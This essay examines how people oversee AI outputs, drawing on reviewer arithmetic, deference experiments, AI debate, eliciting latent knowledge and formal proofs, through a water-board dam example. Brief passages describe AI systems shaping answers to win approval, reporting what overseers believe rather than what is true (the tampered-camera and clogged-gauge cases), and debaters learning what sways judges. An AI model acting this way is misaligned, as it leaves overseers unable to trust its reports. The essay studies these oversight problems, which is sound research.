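Suppose a reviewer flags 60 per cent of a system's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones, and replaces each flagged answer with her own, which is right 70 per cent of the time. If the system is wrong 30 per cent of the time, she corrects 12.6 answers in every hundred and spoils 2.1, so accuracy rises by 10.5 points. If the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, she corrects 0.84 and spoils 2.94, so accuracy falls by 2.1 points. She breaks even when the system is wrong about 6.7 per cent of the time. Her skill stays the same, but as the system improves she has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil.

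Some of the formula's assumptions favour the reviewer and others count against her. It treats r as the same whether or not the system was right, but people and AI systems may well fail on the same hard problems. If the reviewer's replacement is right only 40 per cent of the time when the system is wrong, she breaks even at about 0.11. She does worse still if each question has a single right answer, because then replacing a right answer with a different one always introduces an error. But she may know things that the system doesn't. An engineer who knows that one of the gates sticks in a hard frost could catch nearly every error the system makes by not knowing this, and her review could be worthwhile even if the system was almost always right.

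The formula also counts all errors equally. With e = 0.02, the reviewer spoils 3.5 answers for each one she corrects, so her review still reduces harm if the errors she removes are more than 3.5 times as bad as those she introduces. This is quite plausible for a dam, where releasing too little water for a day may lose some hydropower but releasing too much could flood a street. If she steps in only when she suspects a flood, she will probably do more good than the average figures imply.

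Finally, instead of having her replace the outputs she flags, the board could investigate them by running another simulation or asking an outside engineer. If this further inquiry reaches the right answer 95 per cent of the time and e = 0.02, review raises accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points instead of lowering it by 2.1. However, she flags 11 outputs in every hundred, with about eight false alarms for each real error. A board with a single schedule can do this extra work, but the software company with its thousands of pull requests might not be able to.

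### What people do with an AI system's answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that measured something close to h and f. Including a small additional online sample, 1,372 people took part. They answered questions that bring a tempting wrong answer to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many people wrongly say that the ball costs ten cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

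In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People who had access to it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong. The table gives the share of the chatbot's answers that people overrode after consulting it.

| Condition | Overrode a wrong answer (h) | Overrode a right answer (f) |
|---|---|---|
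| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third, bonus and immediate feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

With 30 seconds per question, people overrode right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, though the time limit had no statistically significant effect on their ability to tell the two apart. A small payment for each correct answer, together with immediate feedback, raised h to 42.3 per cent while f stayed low. So people in the other conditions were able to catch more of the errors than they did. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback, and feedback requires somebody to know the right answer. The board's engineers get feedback every evening in case A, but nobody can give it to them in case B.

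Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. The label may be too strong, because it also covers a person who thought hard about the chatbot's answer but missed the error. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. It is more worrying that people with access to the chatbot in the first experiment rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, against 65.3 per cent for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

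These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a system must be wrong before such people would improve on its answers. Across the experiments, people who overrode a wrong answer found the right one about three times in four. Since each question had one right answer, overriding a right answer always produced an error. With the first experiment's rates for h and f, their review would leave accuracy unchanged if the system were wrong about a third of the time. The questions were designed to trick people, so reviewers working on familiar problems may do much better.

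Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the system and to hurt when the system was better, roughly as the formula would predict.

Medical trials of AI assistance have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate*, another randomised trial, gave 70 clinicians a system designed for collaboration. The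 clinician and the system assessed each case independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the system's opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent using ordinary resources.

The clinicians improved, but this does not show that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The system scored 90 per cent on its own. If clinicians who score 75 per cent unaided adopted its answers on a random half of the cases, they would average 82.5 per cent without evaluating anything. The clinicians' actual scores were not significantly below the system's, so there is no clear sign that they made its answers worse. The careful design of the collaboration may explain why this trial went better than the earlier one, but the two trials also used different systems.

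### Which failures grow with capability

Reviewers' lack of knowledge is the evaluation failure that grows most directly with capability. If a system solves problems that its reviewers can't, and makes fewer obvious mistakes, they have less evidence for judging its outputs. They can learn more and use better instruments, but they may also lose skill if they stop doing the work themselves. Whether a system shapes its outputs to win approval depends first on what developers reward. If they reward approval, a more capable system will probably produce more wrong answers that people accept.

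Overload depends more on how people organise the work. Capable systems can easily produce a thousand plans, but people still decide whether to ask for them, how many people will read them and which ones can go through unread. Lateness also depends partly on organisation, since people choose where to put checks and which records to keep. In case B, it depends mostly on how often large floods come, which better systems won't change. But as systems improve, boards may be tempted to hand over more decisions of this kind, because a system that has done well with daily releases looks like a safe choice for a thirty-year schedule.

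As an AI system makes fewer errors, human review can become less useful, even if people evaluate as well as before. A board whose system has become very good at daily releases might reasonably tell its engineers to stop adjusting them and spend the time on the schedule. The board can justify this in case A because it has counted the system's errors there. It cannot tell whether the engineers' review of the schedule helps or harms, because the break-even calculation requires an error rate and the board has no large floods from which to estimate one.

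## Evaluation with the help of other AI systems

Premise 4 is that people cannot evaluate some AI outputs. The main reply is that unaided reviewers miss many errors but could catch far more with the right help. A juror who can't read a set of accounts, for example, may still recognise a fraud once an accountant shows her that the company paid the same invoice twice. On this view, much of the help with evaluating AI outputs could come from other AI systems.

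The water board could ask a second system to look for faults in the thirty-year schedule (case B) and describe any it finds in terms the engineers can check. This helps only if it raises h, the rate at which the engineers catch bad schedules, by enough to make up for any extra false alarms.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the best-known proposal of this kind in *AI safety via debate*. They point out that a person can demonstrate some tasks for a system to copy. She can't do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. With harder tasks, she may miss a flaw in an answer unless someone shows it to her, and the supposed flaw may turn out to be harmless on closer inspection.

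In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win this zero-sum game.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which seems to rule Bali out. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure at each of these points without knowing enough to be sure, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

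The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

They also explain how a short debate could settle a large question. The full case for an answer is like a tree, with every argument branching into objections and every objection into replies. Nobody could read all of it, but a debate follows a single path. If both sides make their strongest move at each step, the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go, count the score at the end and learn which of them is probably better, even though she could not evaluate their moves.

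This idea has a mathematical version. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that a judge who can do only quick checks accepts Alice's statement x about question q after hearing Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If both debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debaters, the judge could settle only problems she could solve quickly herself. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and people sometimes get easy checks wrong.

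### Splitting a large judgement into small ones

Some questions are hard to check only because they contain so many small ones. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also state how many are below 8. If she truthfully says four, she commits herself to three from 8 to 15, which is one too many, and her opponent, Bob, points to that range. She then says there is one from 8 to 11, which commits her to two from 12 to 15. Bob points to that range, and she says there is one in 12 and 13, which leaves one in 14 and 15. Bob points to those two numbers, and she has to name one as prime. If she names 15, the judge only needs to notice that it is three times five.

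Wherever Alice puts her extra prime, a false total means that her claim about one of the halves is also false. Repeated halving narrows this down to a false claim about a single number, which takes four halvings for sixteen numbers and twenty for a million.

The same method works for some simulations. A thirty-year simulation that moves forward a day at a time has nearly 11,000 steps. Two systems that disagree about the final reservoir levels could state the levels halfway through, narrow the disagreement to one half, and repeat this about fourteen times until only one day is in dispute. An engineer could then work out that day's levels herself. This works only for deterministic simulations, so both systems have to use the same inflows. It also catches only mistakes in running the simulation, which may itself be a poor model of the river. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully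 debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. It is similarly hard to debate a two-hundred-year flood that hasn't happened, although the debaters could at least bring evidence from earlier floods.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train systems. After training, a system can answer without debating, and even during training, a model that predicts people's verdicts can judge most of the debates. A board that adopts a schedule from a system trained this way is relying on the training and has not evaluated the schedule. To evaluate it with AI help, the engineers need a debate about the schedule itself.

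### Experiments with debate

In the first test, in 2018, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge instead of a human. The program recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two systems competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Experiments on debate with human judges had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer exchanges, in which debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read in full, and judges did better than with a single adviser arguing for one answer. In later work without this difference in information, debate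 did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This last result matters for the water board because its engineers can read any document they like and mainly lack the skill to follow the system's reasoning.

Two recent experiments tested people on claims they could not easily judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after people received help.

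| Task and help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims: debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims: debate, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19 claims: one adviser, judges with mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Scientific developments: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific developments: one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Scientific developments: debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

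The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic and the group initially did worse than guessing. If they had all switched to guessing at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50 per cent without anyone learning anything. At the end, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in groups, provide better evidence, because 63.0 per cent of them were right before the discussion began. When Carro and colleagues pooled the two conditions, accuracy was 61.3 per cent overall and 75.0 per cent for the roughly one quarter of judgements in which people were most confident. So debate probably helped, but a board deciding about a dam would want a much more reliable judge.

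The single advisers did not help in either experiment and sometimes did harm. They argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a real adviser that was usually right would do less damage. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed with an adviser more often, and became less accurate, as the adviser became stronger. The engineers should therefore be careful about asking one very capable system to explain why the schedule is good.

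Help from AI may also become less effective as the systems being evaluated improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. AI helpers could improve along with the systems they help evaluate, but the person who has to understand both may fall further behind.

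### Asking a system for what it knows

Debate exposes a fault only if one of the debaters has information about it, and sometimes the system that produced the output already has that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Planners use its predictions to choose actions whose results look good. In an example from Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The diamond might stay there, or someone might tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay.

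The pictures would look the same either way, but a model could predict them by working out what happens in the vault. It would then contain information about the theft that the pictures lack. Christiano and colleagues say that such a model "knows" about the tampering, but they put the word in quotation marks, and they don't need to assume that the model is aware of anything.

At the dam, silt might clog a gauge so that it keeps showing a safe level while the river rises. If the system's model of the river includes the silt, the engineers want it to tell them. They could try training it on questions they can already answer, rewarding correct answers. But a system can do well on those questions by reporting either what its own information supports or what a person looking at the gauges would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that both strategies earn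 the same reward whenever the people are right, so training may produce either one. The strategies give different answers when the gauge is clogged and nobody has noticed, which is when the engineers most need the truth.

The engineers could add cases in which they trusted a clogged gauge and later discovered the mistake. Those cases would penalise the second strategy, but the engineers can't add cases in which they are still mistaken. Alignment Forum's *eliciting latent knowledge* describes the problem as open. A solution would be very useful to the board, but it couldn't supply information the system lacks, such as how the real river behaves in a flood larger than any on record.

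### Proofs that a machine can check

In case C, the schedule comes with a machine-checked proof that, under stated conditions, the upper dam won't overflow. If the proof checker works, the engineers need no help checking the derivation, but they still have to decide whether the proven property is the one they want. The definitions might cover only the water level at noon each day, which would miss a surge at three in the morning, or they might assume that the gates never jam. The property might also be too easy to satisfy. A schedule that kept the reservoir almost empty all year would probably satisfy it too, but would leave the town short of water. The definitions may take up only a few pages, so people can check them for such problems.

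On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI system's proof that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down in a finite time. It came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem*, the proof concerns a fluid under a smooth external force and settles two of the statements in the official formulation of the problem. Showing whether the equations can break down without an external force would take a different theorem.

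*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page written proof to be correct but had learned very little from it. A person can therefore have good reason to believe a theorem without understanding why it is true. That might be enough for the water board in case C to decide whether to adopt the schedule. But if a new town began to draw water from the upper reservoir ten years later, the engineers wouldn't know which parts of the proof still applied.

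The written proof and the formal one can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's two versions and found that they do not match. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five and so is a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

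In a simpler example of this risk, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a faulty proof about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for the same proof in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a correct proof, which the checker accepted. The theorem was true, but the check did not support the written argument. Likewise, an engineer who read the plain-language version of a safety proof could correctly believe that the dam is safe but misunderstand why.

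On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI produced them by posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and warned of possible errors in results without a Lean version. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

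Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs. We would expect this if formal checking works, since a checker should reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign. But the same mistake led to all three withdrawals, so they are weak evidence about how often the other unformalised papers are wrong.

### Evaluating the helper

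The engineers need some reason to trust whatever help they use. If they use a third system to assess the second, they need a reason to rely on the third. With a formal proof, this regress can stop fairly early, at a checker simple enough for people to read and test. But the checker doesn't verify the translation from plain language into formal language. For ten results that OpenAI published in August, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, according to an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If a model's argument is based on a misreading of the question, its formal version may contain the same misreading.

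Debate offers another way to stop the regress. The judge doesn't need to trust either debater as long as each one gains by exposing the other's errors. However, the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments were copies of one model. If that model cannot detect some kind of flaw, neither copy will mention it, and the judge may hear a well-argued debate about a less important flaw.

A similar problem limits what the board gains by adding reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 10 per cent, and the second reviewer has added nothing. More generally, if each misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

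m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5 per cent, so the second reviewer helps half as much as an independent one would. Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. If no copy of a model can detect a certain 5 per cent of errors, a hundred copies will miss them too. More reviewers will also raise more false alarms if the board acts whenever any one of them objects. Two independent reviewers that each flag 10 per cent of good schedules will together flag 19 per cent.

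Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and that a panel's make-up mattered more than its size. When seven judges running on a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. With seven copies of one model, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This suggests that a board should look for helpers that differ, though the results don't show how often the judges missed the same errors.

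AI helpers will sometimes disagree, and the engineers then have to decide what to do. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, when asked about the October manuscripts, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader can use a disagreement like this to decide where to look, but if she can't follow the proof, she won't know which model to believe. She might then compare the models' track records, but she would be judging the source rather than the proof.

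### Whose verdict it is

Suppose a board member has excellent helpers, and with their help she votes against nearly every bad schedule and hardly any good ones. Whether she accepts a schedule now depends on its quality, as premise 2 requires. But if the helpers do all the work of telling good schedules from bad ones, it isn't obvious that she can evaluate schedules, as premise 3 requires.

A judge has to decide whether a factory's waste killed a farmer's fish, and each side calls a chemist as an expert witness. The judge could not have run the tests, but under questioning by the farmer's lawyer, the factory's chemist admits that he took his samples upstream of the waste pipe. She needed the lawyer to bring this out, but she can see for herself why it matters and draw her own conclusion. In another trial, both chemists present equations that she can't follow, so she sides with the one who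 has published more. She may well be right, but she has decided without evaluating the chemistry.

We can tell these cases apart by keeping the helper's conclusion the same and making the reasons worse. If the lawyer had objected only that the chemist took his samples on a Tuesday, the judge in the first trial would not have been persuaded. In the second trial, the judge would not have noticed if the winning chemist had written nonsense.

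The same test applies to the water board. A helper might report that the schedule requires the lower gates to release more water per hour than they can pass. An engineer can look up their capacity and find out if the helper is wrong. If the helper reports only that the schedule has an 83 per cent chance of failing in a large flood, and she flags the schedule because the helper is usually right, she is deferring to it. Most real reviews will mix checking and deferring. She might check the gates herself and take the rainfall statistics on trust.

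The engineer can depend completely on help for one fact, or for several, and still evaluate the schedule if she uses those facts to reach a judgement about its merits. In the same way, a driver relies completely on her speedometer, and we still say that she judged she was going too fast. The speedometer gives her only the speed, so she has to know the limit, notice the children by the road and decide what speed is safe. The engineer has similar work to do when a helper forecasts the river's depth at a bridge, but if the helper shows a red light for every bad schedule, there is nothing left for her to judge.

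This is clearest in case D, the choice between farms and wetlands. Even if the members accepted every forecast from a helper without checking it, they would still have to make the choice themselves. Debate might make them notice something they care about, but a debater trained to win might also learn which descriptions sway them.

In case B, a member may have only the helper's verdict to go on. Voting with it could still be sensible if she has good reason to trust the helper, but any agency she exercises over the schedule comes through her choice of whom to trust.

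## Agency as a choice of whom to trust

People can be careful or careless in choosing whom to trust. A couple who know nothing about roofs might get names from neighbours whose roofs have stayed dry, turn down a man who wants all the money in advance, and hire a woman who has worked in the town for twenty years. They can't judge how she fixes the ridge tiles, but they have done quite a lot to get a sound roof. Perhaps a water board that cannot evaluate its thirty-year schedule (case B) can exercise agency over it in the same way, by carefully choosing whose schedule to adopt.

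This view rejects premise 3, that a person's refusal can depend on an output's quality only if she can evaluate the output. Whether the board accepts a schedule might still depend on its quality, through what the members know about the system, just as a passenger can choose a safer airline by its safety record. But the members have to get this knowledge without judging the schedules.

### Reasons to think that someone else has reasons

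Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He then describes a person A, who has evidence for a claim, and a person B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe the claim too, even if B has not done the research, could never learn to do it, and can neither assess nor understand A's evidence. Otherwise, he says, we would have to conclude that people's beliefs become less rational as their society learns more, since each person could check a smaller share of what is known.

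Hardwig also thinks that a layperson should usually not make up his own mind on questions that experts have studied. He can raise an objection, but only the experts can tell whether it is a good one, and he may have to accept that it is bad "even though it still seems good to him". He may refuse to defer if he has reason to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Someone who tried to be independent about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, replies that epistemic autonomy does not require this kind of independence. If Matheson is right, a board member may still be thinking for herself when she decides whom to rely on and for what.

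Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

However, he says that such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence. For each number in the physics paper, some member of the team had made the measurement or done the analysis. In case B the chain ends with the system, and no person has assessed how well the river's records support the schedule. To justify relying on the system, the board needs evidence that it is reliable.

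### Letting an authority replace one's own judgement

The best-known account of when such reliance is justified comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. His answer, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is the normal justification thesis, which *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out in full. On this thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

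Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, when an authority requires an action, that is a reason for B to do it, but B should not simply add it to the other relevant reasons. In Raz's words, quoted in McMyler (2014), *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, it should "exclude and take the place of some of them". Placani explains that it excludes the reasons against the action that the authority was meant to have weighed already. In her example, the directors of a yacht club ban inflatable slides from the marina. A member who would enjoy a slide should not weigh her enjoyment against the ban, because the directors were supposed to have considered that enjoyment.

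Raz adds two conditions that matter for the water board. The first, independence, is that on the matter in question it must be better to comply with reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. In case D, the choice between farms and wetlands, the members could reasonably think that this condition fails and that they should decide for themselves. The second is that people must be able to know that the authority meets the requirements, since otherwise their belief in its authority is haphazard. So in case B, even if the system produces better schedules than the engineers would, it has no authority over the board unless the members can reliably form the belief that its schedules are better. Placani doubts that people can often meet this second condition.

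In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief. On her version of the pre-emption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something gives me a reason to believe it, and this reason replaces my other relevant reasons instead of adding to them. The authority is justified by my conscientious judgement that a belief is more likely to survive my own conscientious self-reflection if I take it from the authority than if I try to work it out myself. Baril points out in a review of the book that the reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so I would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it. Zagzebski also counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

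The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. As Lange (2025) explains it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, if an authority reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its judgement, and mixing in your own will probably make you less accurate. Suppose a system is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions about a river, an engineer is right about 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32 questions in every hundred, and the system is right on 28.5 of those. If the engineer always defers to the system, 95 per cent of her final answers are right, but if she overrules it in a random fifth of their disagreements, that falls to 90 per cent.

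But by the same numbers, her own judgement is still useful. When she and the system agree, they are right about 98 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the system is right about 89 per cent of the time. If she had replaced her own reasons with the system's answer, she would be 95 per cent confident either way. She should side with the system in both cases, but a disagreement might be a good reason to run another study before opening a gate. The argument therefore supports following an authority's verdict more than it supports setting one's own reasons aside.

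Other philosophers object to pre-emption too. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

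### Deferring to an AI system by default

Lange applies this debate to AI. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial epistemic authority, within its domain, as a reason for belief that replaces her independent reasons for or against the claim. He rejects it because of three older objections to pre-emption, which he thinks are even stronger when applied to AI systems.

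The first objection is that authorities can overlook something that a non-expert knows. An engineer may know that a gate sticks in a hard frost, but if the system has usually been right, she may assume that its output already accounts for this. The second is that pre-emption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Lange thinks that unreliable human experts often reveal themselves by being incoherent or ignoring the standards of their field, whereas AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and have no accessible reasoning. This is less true now that many systems display reasoning that appears to include hesitation and self-correction, though it may not match how they reached their output. The third objection is that a person who gives up her own reasons may get nothing in return. A doctor who sets aside her medical reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer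 understands why she believes it.

Lange therefore treats a system's output as one reason among others, though a weighty one. His practical rule is that a user should defer to an authoritative AI system unless one of these conditions holds:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
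- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

In ordinary cases, this rule often leads to the same actions as pre-emption. Someone who accepts pre-emption can also stop trusting a source that turns out to be biased or outside its field. The clearest difference is the last condition, which allows the engineer to mention the sticking gate even if she has no general doubts about the system.

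She can often do this without being able to evaluate the schedule. She only needs to find out whether the system's inputs included the fault, and if they didn't, she can add it and run the system again. A board member can notice that two systems disagree without understanding either, although she needs their records to know whether they are comparably reliable. She can also ask what tasks the system was tested on, and she doesn't need to know hydrology to see that planning a daily release is a different task from planning a thirty-year schedule. It is harder to say whether floods in a warmer climate are a new domain.

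Recurring errors are the main difficulty, because people have to recognise an error before they can notice that it recurs. The gauges reveal errors in case A, today's water release, but in case B the engineers may have no evidence of errors in large floods because no large floods have happened. If they treated that lack of evidence as permission to defer, the rule would favour the systems that people can check least.

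Lange can reply that his rule applies only to systems that have shown sustained accuracy in their domain and provide ways to check their reliability and detect when to stop deferring. He thinks few current systems meet this standard easily, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. This answers the objection, but it means the board should not defer by default in case B.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

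Some philosophers think that no AI system could be an authority, however well it performed. According to Lange, the philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Rico Hauswald thinks it is enough to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and therefore argues that AI systems can be authorities. Lange agrees that some may be.

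Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject this view. They argue that expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems don't have. But they also think that a person who makes such a system her own can form a hybrid with it, that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and that we should trust the hybrid. An engineer who has worked with the daily releases for years and knows when to be suspicious of them might be part of such a hybrid. It is much less clear how anyone could form one with a schedule whose main test may never happen.

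Boisseau (2026) argues against the common analogy between AI systems and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that people who use the analogy need only claim that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

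Their reply seems right as far as the board is concerned. If a thermometer can be an authority, a system doesn't need beliefs to be one, and the board should ask how accurate the system has been and in what conditions, as it would with a thermometer. McMyler would object that authority requires an act such as telling, which people generally perform to give someone else a reason. I can copy my neighbour's gardening without her having any authority over me, because she hasn't told me to do anything. Even if he is right, the members can rely on the system as they would copy a good gardener, and they still need to know how good it is.

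Understanding causes could also matter. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that medicine looks for causes as well as accurate correlations, and that AI cannot be an authority in medicine as long as this is so. The amount of snow in the hills might predict a river's spring flow for fifty years, then stop predicting it when a forest is felled. A hydrologist who knows how the forest affects snowmelt could foresee this. The concern is more serious for a thirty-year schedule than for a daily release, because more can change in thirty years. However, some AI systems may represent causes better than others, so the board would have to find out how well its own system does so.

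### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose two rival systems offer the board different schedules. Hardwig says that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson must suspend judgement or choose on a basis that isn't rational. Goldman is more hopeful in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), which describes five sources of evidence a novice could use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

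A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise. It can mislead even when the experts are people, because some are better debaters, and it is probably much weaker for AI systems. Developers can train a system to answer objections fluently whether or not the output it is defending is any good.

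Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that seeing a system's reasoning can lead users to defer to it. Many systems produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the final answer, and users often see these steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues think the steps make a system look able to reason on a person's behalf, and that users defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do.

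The paper draws on several earlier experiments and reports no new one. In one, some participants who saw a medical AI system's explanation conflict with known facts commented that "the model must know something I don't". In others, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In a study of skin diagnoses, explanations made laypeople more likely to rely too much on the system, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

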